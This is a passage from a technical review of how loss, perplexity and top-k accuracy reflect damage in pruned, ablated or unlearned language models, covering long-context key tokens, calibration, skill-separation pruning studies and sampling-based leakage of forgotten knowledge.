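The best evidence that averaging loss over many easy tokens can hide errors on important ones comes from work on long contexts. Most tokens in a document are predictable from the previous sentence or two, and only a few depend on something thousands of tokens earlier. These studies mostly compare intact models, but ablating the attention heads that retrieve distant information would damage predictions of the same few tokens.

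*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which could handle only 4,096 tokens of context, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. The paper's explanation is that perplexity mainly reflects how well a model uses local information.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation directly in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, first using LongEval, a benchmark in which a model has to retrieve a number from a long list. Most tokens in the expected reply are boilerplate that the model can produce from the question alone. For two models and prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the boilerplate showed almost no relation to it.

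Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues had a strong model score every token twice, once with the full context and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. They kept a token if the full context raised its log-probability by more than 2 nats and gave it a probability above about 0.14. The second condition drops tokens that are hard to predict with any amount of context. They call the perplexity over the remaining tokens LongPPL. They computed it for a range of models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, and correlated it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks.

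| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

A perfect linear predictor would have a correlation of −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores. Ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with LongBench scores and a slight positive correlation with scores on the other two benchmarks. The measures being compared differ only in which tokens they average, so the logarithm isn't the cause here.

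*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) gives an idea of how rare such tokens are. In 10,000 sequences of government reports, most of them 32,768 tokens long, a similar test selected 1.42% of the tokens. If an ablation raised the loss on each of these tokens by one nat and left the loss on all other tokens unchanged, the mean loss would rise by only 0.014 nats.

Researchers have found the same gap with other methods. Position interpolation scales a long text's position numbers to fit the range the model saw in training. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that this lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity on long arithmetic problems from over 100 to 4.39 at 8,192 tokens, but warns that lower perplexity does not guarantee successful reasoning over the long context. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compares models with small differences in architecture and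 finds at most a slight correlation between training loss and long-context ability.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites experiments by Lu and colleagues in which ordinary perplexity did track long-context performance among variants of one base model. Ablation studies also compare variants of one model. But the variants in those experiments differ in how they extend the context, so perplexity might track their performance well and still fail to reveal the damage from an ablation that destroys one narrow ability.

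LongPPL also has limits. Fang and colleagues found that it stopped distinguishing between models when each model chose its own key tokens, so an ablated model shouldn't choose the tokens for its own test. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than 10 key tokens because their scores were sometimes enormous. On short texts, LongPPL may not be worth the extra work. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares styles of written-out reasoning, two versions of LongPPL were weaker predictors than ordinary perplexity, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 against 0.82.

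### A pruned model that prefers the wrong name

Faumi and Sumanathilaka found selective damage in a GPT-2 model they had pruned. They gave it 300 sentences like "Mary gave the apple to" and checked whether it ranked the right name above the wrong one. They measured perplexity separately, on 1,000 simple children's stories.

| Model | Perplexity | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5 | 94.8% |
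| 30% of heads pruned, smallest weights first | 23.4 | 51.4% |
| 30% of neurons pruned, smallest weights first | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| 30% of heads pruned at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |

Chance is 50%, so the model that scored 17.7% was systematically choosing the wrong name rather than guessing. Yet its perplexity was only about half that of the randomly pruned model, which did better on the names. An engineer judging by perplexity alone would pick the model that chose the wrong name more often.

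Perplexity misranked these two models, but it still showed that both were damaged, since each had a perplexity more than six times the original's 11.5. The random pruning used a single seed, so a model with another draw of heads removed might have ranked differently. Faumi and Sumanathilaka explain the misranking by saying that the other pruning method removes the largest neurons, which carry information about names and positions, but by their own description it removes the neurons with the smallest weights.

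### Lost information and lost calibration

A rise in loss can mean that a model knows less about what comes next, or that it attaches the wrong confidence to what it still knows. Veličković and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which there are two possible answers and a model always gives its choice the same probability c. If the model is right a fraction a of the time, its loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

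When choosing between two options, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives its choices a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.611 nats. A model that is right 80% of the time but gives its choices a probability of 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.929, despite being more accurate. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 87% to match the first model's loss. Loss can also hide damage when the original model is underconfident. An ablation that cut accuracy from 90% to 80% but raised confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 would lower the loss from 0.551 to 0.500.

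To see how often this matters, they saved a small transformer every 100 steps while training it to detect whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the saved versions. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst losses. Ablation is somewhat similar, since it gives a model's later layers inputs unlike those in training, but the effect may not be as strong there.

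A researcher can separate the two kinds of damage by refitting the temperature after the ablation:

1. Divide all of the ablated model's logits by one number T, and choose the T that gives the lowest loss on a sample of text.
2. Measure the loss on different text with that T.
3. Do the same for the original model.

The gap between the two refitted losses is the damage that no single temperature can repair. In the A/B/C/D example from the previous section, that gap is only 0.05 of the total rise of 0.78 nats. In the two-answer case, refitting gives the more accurate model the lower loss, 0.500 against the other's 0.611.

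Refitting the original model matters most for assistants. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning can worsen their calibration. If the original model is overconfident, an ablation could lower its loss merely by making it less confident.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives the method a theoretical basis. It splits the loss into calibration error, which comes from stating the wrong probabilities, and refinement error, which remains even when the probabilities are as accurate as the model's outputs allow. In a simple model with normally distributed data, the loss after refitting the temperature equals the refinement error. For a language model, the refitted loss is better treated as an upper limit on the refinement error, because a more flexible correction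 might lower the loss further.

Few researchers, if any, seem to have applied this test to language models with pruned weights. The closest experiment is in *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026), which speeds up models that take both images and text by discarding parts of the image representation, without changing the weights. The models answered yes-or-no questions about which objects were in a picture. The paper fitted a new temperature on half the images and tested it on the other half.

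The original model's temperature did not calibrate the pruned models well. With one pruning method, it left an average gap of 0.178 between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Fitting a new temperature to each pruned model reduced this gap to 0.07 or less for every method, but did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the original model was more confident in the right one 80.1% of the time, while the pruned model was more confident in it only 67.4% of the time, both before and after refitting.

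Much of that difference was recoverable, though it looks like lost information. The pruned models' mistakes were mostly "no" answers about objects that were present, and a correction that also took the answer into account raised the figure to at least 81% for every method. So refitting the temperature can show that some damage is only miscalibration, but the damage that remains may not be permanent.

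Changing a pruned model's sampling temperature provides weaker evidence. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) removed one or two layers from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B and tested it on mathematics competition problems. With one layer removed and the largest token budget, the model solved 36% of the problems under greedy decoding and 48% at a temperature of 0.7. With two layers removed, it solved at most 15% at any temperature. The paper concludes that changing the temperature does not restore the lost reasoning ability. But it did not choose the temperature by minimising loss, so these results cannot show how much of the rise in loss was due to miscalibration.

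## What do the two measures say when pruning is meant to remove a skill?

Researchers who prune a model to remove a skill have to compare the damage on two kinds of text. That comparison can look quite different in top-k accuracy than in cross-entropy loss.

Nicky Pochinkov's *LLM Modularity* (2023) tried to separate coding from general language ability in OPT and Galactica, two families of models from Meta. He used the Pile as general text and a collection of GitHub files as code. For each MLP neuron, he counted how often its activation was above zero on code and on the Pile, then deleted the neurons with the highest code-to-Pile ratio. For neurons in the attention heads, he mostly compared activation sizes. He then measured the pruned model's activations, deleted another batch, and repeated this until most or all of the neurons were gone.

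### Accuracy without the most common tokens

Pochinkov scored the pruned models by top-1 and top-10 accuracy. He also computed both scores in a variant he calls Skip50, which ignores every position where the actual next token is one of the 50 most common in the dataset. In the Pile, these tokens include the line break, the comma, "the" and "of". He considered them easy to predict, and doubted that anyone cares much how well a model predicts them.

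An invented example shows what difference this can make. Suppose the 50 most common tokens make up 40% of a text.

| Model | Common tokens | Other tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 45% | 55% |
| Pruned | 60% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of accuracy lost | 14% | 67% | 40% |

Ordinary accuracy suggests that the model lost two-fifths of its ability. Skip50 accuracy, which is the "other tokens" column, suggests that it lost two-thirds.

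Common tokens are not always easy to predict, though. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024), a follow-up to the 2023 study, prints the list for Python, which includes "import", "self", "def" and the closing bracket. Knowing where a bracket closes is part of knowing how to code, so Skip50 excludes some of the skill it should measure. Pochinkov also changed datasets after making his lists and did not recompute them, though he believes the results still hold qualitatively.

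Each score used 100,000 next-token predictions from only about 100 texts. Predictions within one text are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than 100,000.

### Separability as an area

Pochinkov's way of summarising his results works better with accuracy than it would with loss. After each pruning step he plotted accuracy on code against accuracy on the Pile, and he calls the path through these points a pruning trajectory. It starts at the original model in the upper right corner and runs towards the lower left, where a model that has lost all its abilities would sit. Because accuracy cannot fall below 0, every trajectory stays inside a square and the area under it is finite. Loss has no upper limit, so a plot of losses has no fixed corner where trajectories end.

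Random pruning hurts both skills about equally and gives a roughly diagonal line. Perfectly selective pruning would first use up all the accuracy on code, with no change on the Pile, and so follow the edges of the square. Pochinkov scaled the area so that the diagonal has an area of 1 and the two extremes have areas of 0 and 2. Then

separability = 100 × |1 − area|

An area of 1.7 and an area of 0.3 both mean 70% separability. For a trajectory with a single bend, the percentage equals the difference between the two drops in accuracy at the bend. For example, if a model has lost 80% of its code accuracy and 10% of its general accuracy at the bend, and the trajectory then runs straight to zero on both, the separability is 70%.

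| Skills to separate | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code from general text | about 45–65% | up to about 65–75% |
| Python from code in general | about 0–20% | about 20–35% |

These figures show that coding is well separated from general text, and suggest that skills are somewhat more separate in larger models. Python overlaps much more with other programming languages, and in the smallest models selective pruning was barely better than random pruning.

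The percentages are biased in both directions. The Pile contains some code, so a model that forgets how to code must also do worse on the Pile, which makes the skills look less separable than they are. But the area covers the whole trajectory, even the part where the model has lost most of its accuracy on everything and nobody would use it, which makes the skills look more separable. Pochinkov thought it would make more sense to look only at models whose loss stays close to the original, because small changes in loss can go with large differences in capability, and he warned that his results might then look worse.

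In the models with 125 million parameters, only ordinary top-10 accuracy stalled, at about 30%, while in larger models it kept falling. Pochinkov suspected that the cause was a sub-skill that code and general text share. In OPT-125M, the top-10 trajectories for removing code and for removing everything else also had different shapes, while the Skip50 trajectories were nearly symmetrical. This suggests that common tokens are responsible, because a model can often include them in its ten guesses without using the context.

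### Accuracy that comes back

Accuracy sometimes rose as Pochinkov and Schoots deleted more neurons from OPT-1.3B. This happened when they chose all the neurons at once, from the original model's activations, instead of measuring the activations again after each step. Late in the pruning, top-10 accuracy on code improved over several consecutive steps.

One explanation is that models have backup components, which take over when the component that normally does a job is removed. Pochinkov and Schoots cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) for this effect, and it is their reason for pruning in small steps. Pochinkov also guesses that some neurons suppress a concept, so the concept returns when they are removed. Zeroing some neurons may also have given later layers misleading inputs, as in the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, and deleting the affected neurons may then have undone part of the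 harm.

Under any of these explanations, the earlier low score understated what the model still contained, unless the rise came entirely from guessing common tokens more often, which Skip50 accuracy could rule out. Nobody retrained the model between the two measurements, so it cannot have learned anything about code in that time. Low accuracy at one stage of pruning therefore shows that the model does not currently use the skill, but it is weak evidence that the skill is gone.

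Pochinkov and Schoots found a similar pattern when they pruned models to remove toxic language. They generated 1,000 comments from each model and used a classifier to score each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. In OPT-1.3B, the share of comments scoring above 0.8 dropped and stayed low under further pruning, but the average toxicity could rise again. The share above 0.8 behaves like top-k accuracy here because it counts only the comments that pass a cutoff.

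In a more extreme example, pruning 0.5% of LLaMA 2 7B's MLP and attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 7.90 to 7.94, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second pruning step of the same size, the MMLU score could drop to 0% and perplexity could exceed 100,000. The share of toxic comments was still zero, so that measure did not distinguish the ruined model from the useful one. The ruined model's average toxicity rose because its text was garbled.

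### The same pruned models on two scales

For their main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots ranked MLP neurons by their average absolute activation on code, divided by the same average on the Pile. They filtered GitHub text out of the Pile and pruned 2% of the neurons in each of 50 steps. They report top-1 accuracy and perplexity for the same pruned models, which makes it possible to compare the two scales. For OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they used, they pick out these points:

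| Measure | Change on code | Change on general text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy, lighter pruning | 35% lower | 5% lower | 7 |
| Top-1 accuracy, heavier pruning | 80% lower | 20% lower | 4 |
| Perplexity | 64 times higher | 2 times higher | 32 |
| The same perplexities, as loss | 4.16 nats higher | 0.69 nats higher | 6 |

(The last row follows from the one above it, because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The perplexity figures need not come from the same pruning step as either pair of accuracies.)

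Perplexity makes the pruning look far more selective than accuracy does, mostly because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Suppose pruning always raised the loss on code six times as much as the loss on general text, so that selectivity measured in nats stayed the same. With little pruning, perplexity might rise 8-fold on code and 1.4-fold on general text, a ratio of about 6. With more pruning, the increases would be 64-fold and 2-fold, a ratio of 32, and later 4,096-fold and 4-fold, a ratio of 1,024.

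Accuracy distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. A model that has lost 80% of its code accuracy has only 20% left to lose, while its general accuracy can still fall a long way. The ratio must therefore shrink towards 1 as pruning continues, even if each batch of neurons is as specialised as the last. Loss is the fairest of the three scales for comparing early and late stages of pruning, and its ratio of 6 lies between the two accuracy ratios. However, a few tokens with very large losses could account for much of the rise on code, and the averages alone can't show whether they do.

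The appendices suggest that the choice of measure affects the size of the result more than its direction. Pochinkov and Schoots plotted loss for the same runs and found the main conclusions unchanged. The pruning looked slightly more selective with top-10 accuracy under Skip50 than with ordinary top-1 accuracy.

That last finding may not hold for every model. They report that in OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drop on code and the drop on general text at any stage of MLP pruning was 59.6 with top-1 accuracy and 65.6 with top-10 Skip50 accuracy. But in Pythia-1.4B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, it was 46.2 with top-1 and 38.7 with Skip50. The comparison is rough because the top-1 figures cover 50 pruning steps and the Skip50 figures cover 20. The Skip50 table also lists identical gaps for OPT-1.3B and Galactica-1.3B in two of its three rows, which might be a copying error.

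None of these ratios shows how much coding ability remains. Before pruning, the smaller OPT-1.3B predicted 70.5% of code tokens and 51.3% of Pile tokens correctly. If OPT-6.7B started from the same figures, losing 80% of its code accuracy and 20% of its Pile accuracy would leave it with 14% on code and 41% on the Pile, though some of the code tokens it still got right would be spaces and line breaks. OPT-1.3B's loss on code was 1.88 nats, and adding 4.16 gives about 6.0, well below the 10.8 of a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens.

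Both studies also measured only next-token prediction, which Pochinkov calls a proxy and "not actually a task that anyone cares about". Neither tested whether a pruned model could write a program. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether they had removed knowledge of coding principles or only the ability to handle text formatted like code. A large drop in accuracy on GitHub files could result from either. More recent work measures the skill itself. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, for example, reports that mathematics performance collapsed when five attention heads were removed. Pochinkov and Schoots, by contrast, found that whole attention heads were the least selective components to prune, though they were removing a different skill and chose the heads differently.

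### What greedy decoding misses

Suppose an answer's key token had a probability of 0.64 in the original model and 0.01 after pruning, a 64-fold drop. Another token now ranks first, so top-1 accuracy counts a miss and greedy decoding never produces the answer. But a user who samples 64 responses has a 47% chance of seeing it at least once.

How much this matters depends on what the researcher wanted to remove. A program needs dozens of suitable tokens in a row. If each had a probability of 0.01, just two in a row would appear only about once in 10,000 attempts. But a name, a date or a password may need only one or two unlikely tokens, and leaking it once can be enough to cause harm.

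The best evidence on this comes from machine unlearning, which usually removes knowledge by further training instead of pruning. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The model seemed to have forgotten the answers under greedy decoding, but it still gave some of them when they sampled its responses.

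They used the number of leaks for each question to calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next response would leak. This bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound also depends on the number of samples, so this doesn't mean the model leaked at least 10% of the time on those questions. At 99% confidence, a question with no leaks would have a bound of 21% after 20 samples and 0.46% after 1,000.

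They also used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and sampled 1,024 answers to one question. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Unlearning methods with identical scores under greedy decoding had very different spreads of scores under sampling. Across the benchmark, two of the methods had about the same average score under sampling as under greedy decoding. So for those models, greedy decoding was a fair guide to the typical answer but not to the most revealing ones.

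Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, object that even an average over samples is the wrong summary, because an attacker can keep trying. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. (Here k counts whole responses, while in top-k accuracy it counts guesses at one token.) If every response leaks independently with probability p, and a response scores either 0 or 1, then

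leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, this is 1% for one response, 47% for 64 and 72% for 128. In their experiments on three unlearning benchmarks, leakage rose sharply with k in almost all settings. Their training method kept it near zero on TOFU even at 128 responses, so some leakage is avoidable.

In the same experiments, sampling and greedy decoding ranked the unlearning methods in the same order for almost all benchmarks and methods. Greedy decoding may therefore be adequate for choosing between methods, but it could badly mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a secret is safe.

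Taking the worst of many samples can also exaggerate what a model remembers. In one of their examples, a news article says that bus route 669 will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. One unlearned model gave an irrelevant answer under greedy decoding, but the worst of its 64 samples began with 669. The comparison model labelled "Retrain", the usual name for a model trained without the text to be forgotten, also produced 669 in its worst sample. The question mentions route 666, so 669 is a plausible guess. Leakage is evidence of memory only if it exceeds what a model that never saw the text would produce.

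Scholten and colleagues propose training a model to have low entropy on the questions it should forget, and setting its temperature to 0 when it is confident. This makes sampled answers nearly as safe as greedy ones. Reisizadeh and colleagues criticise the approach for making the model's output less varied. They argue that good unlearning should remove the sensitive tokens and keep the variety. Setting the temperature to 0 leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, so anyone who can raise it again may be able to recover more of what the model was meant to forget.

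### When teacher forcing reveals more

Greedy decoding and teacher-forced top-1 accuracy both use the model's first choice, but they can give different results when testing what the model remembers. Reisizadeh and colleagues show an example in which the model rarely writes the first token of a sensitive answer, but assigns very high probability to the rest once that token is present. Greedy decoding never reaches the rest of the answer, whereas teacher forcing does because it supplies the first token.

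Suppose a forbidden answer has four tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.001 and, once it has that token, gives each of the others 0.95. Under greedy decoding, it reveals none of the answer. Its teacher-forced top-1 accuracy is 75%, which suggests that it remembers most of the answer. Its average loss is 1.77 nats, nearly all from the first token, but a model that gives all four tokens moderately low probabilities could have the same average. The loss at each token would also suggest that the model remembers most of the answer.

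The pruning studies are less exposed to this problem than tests that only check a model's greedy answers, because their teacher-forced accuracy on code also scores every later token of each line, given the correct preceding tokens. It can still count a token as wrong when that token has dropped to second place with a probability of 0.3, even though its loss would be fairly low.

### A lower probability is not proof of removal

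A low probability, like a low rank, does not show that knowledge is gone, because a model can give very little probability to one wording of a fact and still state the fact in another.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning on TOFU. The original model answered a question about one of the invented authors by saying that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, the probability score of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still answered that she mainly writes in English.

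Minus the log of the probability score for the reference wording had risen by 2.8 nats, but the greedy output still stated the fact. This is the reverse of the Harry Potter case, where the targeted knowledge was missing from the greedy answers but still present in the rest of the distribution. Li and colleagues attribute the fact's survival to what they call the squeezing effect. Probabilities must sum to 1, so when training lowers the probability of one answer, the probability of others must rise. These tend to be answers that were already likely, including rewordings of the same fact.

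The problem could be worse for a skill than for a fact, since there are many ways to write a correct program. A pruned model might get worse at predicting the variable names, comments and licence notices in GitHub files, which would raise its loss on those files, but still write working code in a different style. The squeezing effect may be weaker in pruning, which does not target one particular wording as this kind of training does, but a rise in loss on fixed text is ambiguous in the same way.

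A probability of zero can also indicate general damage. Li and colleagues tested gradient ascent, which trains a model to increase its loss on the text it should forget. One resulting model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". Its probability and ROUGE-L scores were both 0.00, which counts as perfect forgetting on both measures. When training aims to raise the loss, a high loss is weak evidence of selective removal. Detecting the damage requires the model's score on other text.

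*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy and perplexity are not enough to judge how much a model has forgotten, because small changes near the logits can distort both while the model's internal features stay intact. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasising keywords in the prompt often recovered the supposedly forgotten knowledge. When current methods removed knowledge more thoroughly, general performance tended to collapse.

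A stronger test is to retrain the damaged model on the forgotten material and count the steps it needs to regain its original performance. If it reaches that level much faster than a model that never had the skill, some of the skill probably remained after pruning. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning removes a behaviour more thoroughly than methods that only hide it, but they did not run this test because retraining large language models is expensive.

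## How do the two measures behave when most of a model is removed?

The score of a badly damaged model means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. The simplest guesser gives all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. Its loss is ln V, and its expected top-k accuracy is k/V. A frequency guesser also ignores the context, but it uses how common each token is. It always lists the k most common tokens, so its top-k accuracy is the share of the text that those tokens make up.

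Pochinkov and colleagues, who ablated up to all of the attention neurons in several models, do not report what a frequency guesser would score on their text. Zipf's law gives a rough estimate. It is the observation that the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. If tokens followed it exactly, the guessers would score:

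| Guesser | Vocabulary | Top-1 | Top-10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 32,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 10.37 |
| Frequency | 32,000 | 9% | 27% | 7.3 |
| Uniform | 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 10.82 |
| Frequency | 50,000 | 9% | 26% | 7.6 |

The top-1 estimate is probably a little high, since "the" makes up only about 5% to 7% of the words in ordinary English. The top-10 estimate is close to the roughly 30% accuracy at which Pochinkov's pruned 125-million-parameter models stalled. A damaged model with a top-10 accuracy of 25% may therefore not use its context.

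A damaged model's loss can exceed ln V. To see where the extra loss comes from, write u(max) for the highest logit at a position and u(actual) for the logit of the token that came next. Then

loss = [u(max) − u(actual)] + ln Σⱼ exp(uⱼ − u(max))

The last term is always between 0 and ln V. Any loss beyond ln V must come from the gap between the highest logit and the actual token's logit. That gap doubles when every logit doubles, so a very high loss depends heavily on the scale of the logits.

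### Random attention neurons, 10% at a time

Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen attention neurons, another 10% at each step, until none were left, using three random seeds. These neurons are the numbers inside each attention head just before its output weights combine them. Besides OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, the researchers tested RoBERTa Large, which fills in hidden or scrambled tokens, and ViT, an image classifier.

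The experiment compared peak, mean and zero ablation with three kinds of resampling, which took replacement activations from random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, which had a top-1 accuracy of 60.05% and a loss of 1.89 before ablation.

| Replacement | Top-1, 50% ablated | Loss, 50% ablated | Top-1, 90% ablated | Loss, 90% ablated |
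|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 51.30% | 2.35 | 11.70% | 6.45 |
| Mean | 49.71% | 2.43 | 10.84% | 6.87 |
| Zero | 48.03% | 2.49 | 9.53% | 6.75 |
| Random characters | 27.01% | 4.52 | 1.03% | 12.71 |
| Random tokens | 26.10% | 4.71 | 7.41% | 7.25 |
| Generated text | 17.93% | 5.88 | 4.11% | 10.80 |

With peak ablation, removing the first half of the neurons lowered accuracy by 8.75 percentage points and raised loss by 0.46 nats, or about 19 points per nat. Going from 50% to 90% removal lowered accuracy by another 39.6 points and raised loss by another 4.10 nats, about 10 points per nat. At 90%, going from peak ablation to random characters lowered accuracy by 10.7 points and raised loss by 6.26 nats, less than 2 points per nat. OPT 1.3B followed a similar path under peak ablation. Its accuracy fell from 55.05% to 44.54% to 12.81%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.93 to 6.33.

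With 90% of its attention neurons set to their peak values, Mistral did only slightly better than the estimates for a frequency guesser, which are 9% accuracy and a loss of 7.3 nats. That is a poor result even for a model without attention, which would still receive the current token and could use it to predict "States" after "United".

The two worst models in the table had losses above 10.37 nats, the loss from giving each of Mistral's 32,000 tokens equal probability. Yet one of them, the model with activations from generated text, predicted the correct token at 4.11% of positions, over 1,300 times as often as uniform guessing would. It still ranked tokens much better than chance, but its loss was high because it gave too much probability to wrong tokens.

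Accuracy also depended on the replacement value, ranging from 17.93% to 51.30% with half of Mistral's attention neurons removed. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that moving a neuron away from its resting value, usually near zero, adds noise, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. If so, noise rather than lost information caused most of the damage in the resampled models.

ViT fell to about chance level on both measures. It had to sort 1,000 images into 1,000 classes, so uniform guessing would get one image right on average and have a loss of 6.91. With 90% of its attention neurons ablated, ViT got between about two and five right, depending on the method, and its loss was between 6.99 and 7.13. The two measures rank the methods differently, but the gaps in accuracy are a few images at most, and accuracy varied by about as much between seeds.

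### When accuracy and loss pick different methods

For the three text models at 50% and 90% ablation, one can compare 90 pairs of methods. Accuracy and loss put 86 of them in the same order. These are the other four, with the spread that Pochinkov and colleagues give for each score:

| Model | Methods | Top-1 accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 50% | Random characters / random tokens | 25.97 ± 2.24 / 27.51 ± 1.02 | 4.53 ± 0.20 / 4.89 ± 0.13 |
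| Mistral, 90% | Mean / zero | 10.84 ± 0.32 / 9.53 ± 0.34 | 6.87 ± 0.12 / 6.75 ± 0.04 |
| RoBERTa, 90% | Zero / random tokens | 11.20 ± 0.60 / 7.55 ± 0.06 | 12.99 ± 0.54 / 11.32 ± 0.09 |
| RoBERTa, 90% | Mean / random tokens | 10.46 ± 0.22 / 7.55 ± 0.06 | 13.31 ± 0.60 / 11.32 ± 0.09 |

The paper doesn't define the spread, but it is presumably a standard deviation over the three seeds. The disagreement in OPT could easily be chance, because the gap in accuracy is smaller than the spread. In Mistral the accuracy gap looks real, but the gap in loss is no larger than the spread for mean ablation.

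The RoBERTa disagreements are better supported, because each gap is at least three times the larger of the two spreads on both measures. According to the paper's text, random tokens did best on both accuracy and loss when most of RoBERTa was ablated. At 90% ablation, however, the paper's table shows this only for loss.

At 90% removal, every method left RoBERTa with a higher loss than a uniform guess, which is about 10.8 nats for its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Random tokens may therefore have had the lowest loss only because they made the model less confident in its mistakes. Refitting the temperature would test this. It would lower the loss of all these models to 10.8 nats or less, and might change their ranking.

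### Pruning 60% to 80% of the weights

Weight pruning produces similar collapses in perplexity and benchmark accuracy. Cunegatti, Custode and Iacca (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Adaptive Neuron Alignment Based Pruning without Re-Training*, pruned individual weights from several models and tested the pruned models on three collections of text and seven benchmarks. Three benchmarks offer two choices per question and the other four offer four choices, so random guessing would average 35.7% accuracy.

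They gave these results for Mistral 7B with a pruning method called MULTIFLOW. The perplexities are for WikiText2, and the loss is their logarithm.

| Weights removed | Perplexity | Loss | Mean benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 167.7 | 5.12 | 32.51% |
| 70% | 937 | 6.84 | 32.76% |
| 80% | 4,290 | 8.36 | 31.98% |

Benchmark accuracy had already reached its floor at 60% sparsity, while perplexity rose another 26-fold after that. With Wanda, the original LLaMA 7B stayed accurate up to a slightly higher sparsity. Its accuracy fell from 50.39% at 60% sparsity to 36.90% at 70% and 31.66% at 80%, while its perplexity rose from 10.7 to 85.1 to 5,220. At 70%, its accuracy was only about one point above that of random answers, yet its perplexity rose another 61-fold between 70% and 80%.

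Perplexity keeps changing in badly damaged models, but it isn't necessarily the better measure for them, because some of that change has little to do with what the models can do. Here are four pruned versions of LLaMA-2 7B from the same experiments. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, and ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, most with four options.

| Pruning | WikiText2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | ARC-Easy | Mean accuracy |
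|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 70% | 78 | 81 | 30.4% | 34.4% |
| Magnitude, 60% | 6,890 | 42,700 | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Magnitude, 70% | 142,000 | 10,200 | 28.5% | 32.9% |
| Magnitude, 80% | 55,800 | 52,600 | 26.1% | 34.2% |

The model with 60% of its weights removed by magnitude had a perplexity on WikiText2 about 88 times that of the Wanda model, but it answered far more science questions correctly. Its perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, was worse than that of a uniform guess over LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, assuming that Cunegatti and colleagues computed perplexity per token, as is usual. When they removed another 10% of the weights, perplexity on C4 fell by three quarters, but ARC-Easy accuracy dropped almost to chance.

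A multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of a few answers with one another, so a model can get a question right even if it gives all of them tiny probabilities. Perplexity also depends on how much probability the model gives to every other continuation. This explains how the 60% model could do well on the multiple-choice test and still have terrible perplexity.

The benchmark average can also be misleading for badly pruned models, because a model can score well above or below chance by always giving the same answer. BoolQ, one of the seven benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions. Many of the badly pruned models scored exactly 37.83% or 62.17% on it. These scores add up to 100%, as expected if some models always answered "no" and others always answered "yes".

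That can be enough to decide a comparison. With 80% of its weights removed by Wanda, Microsoft's small model Phi-2 averaged 36.21% on the benchmarks. DSnoT, a refinement that changes which weights are removed, lowered the average to 32.73%. Phi-2's BoolQ score fell from 62.17% to 38.04%, which accounts for 3.45 of the 3.48 points lost. Perplexity improved from 20,500 to 15,300. Neither difference is good evidence that one of these pruned models is more useful than the other.

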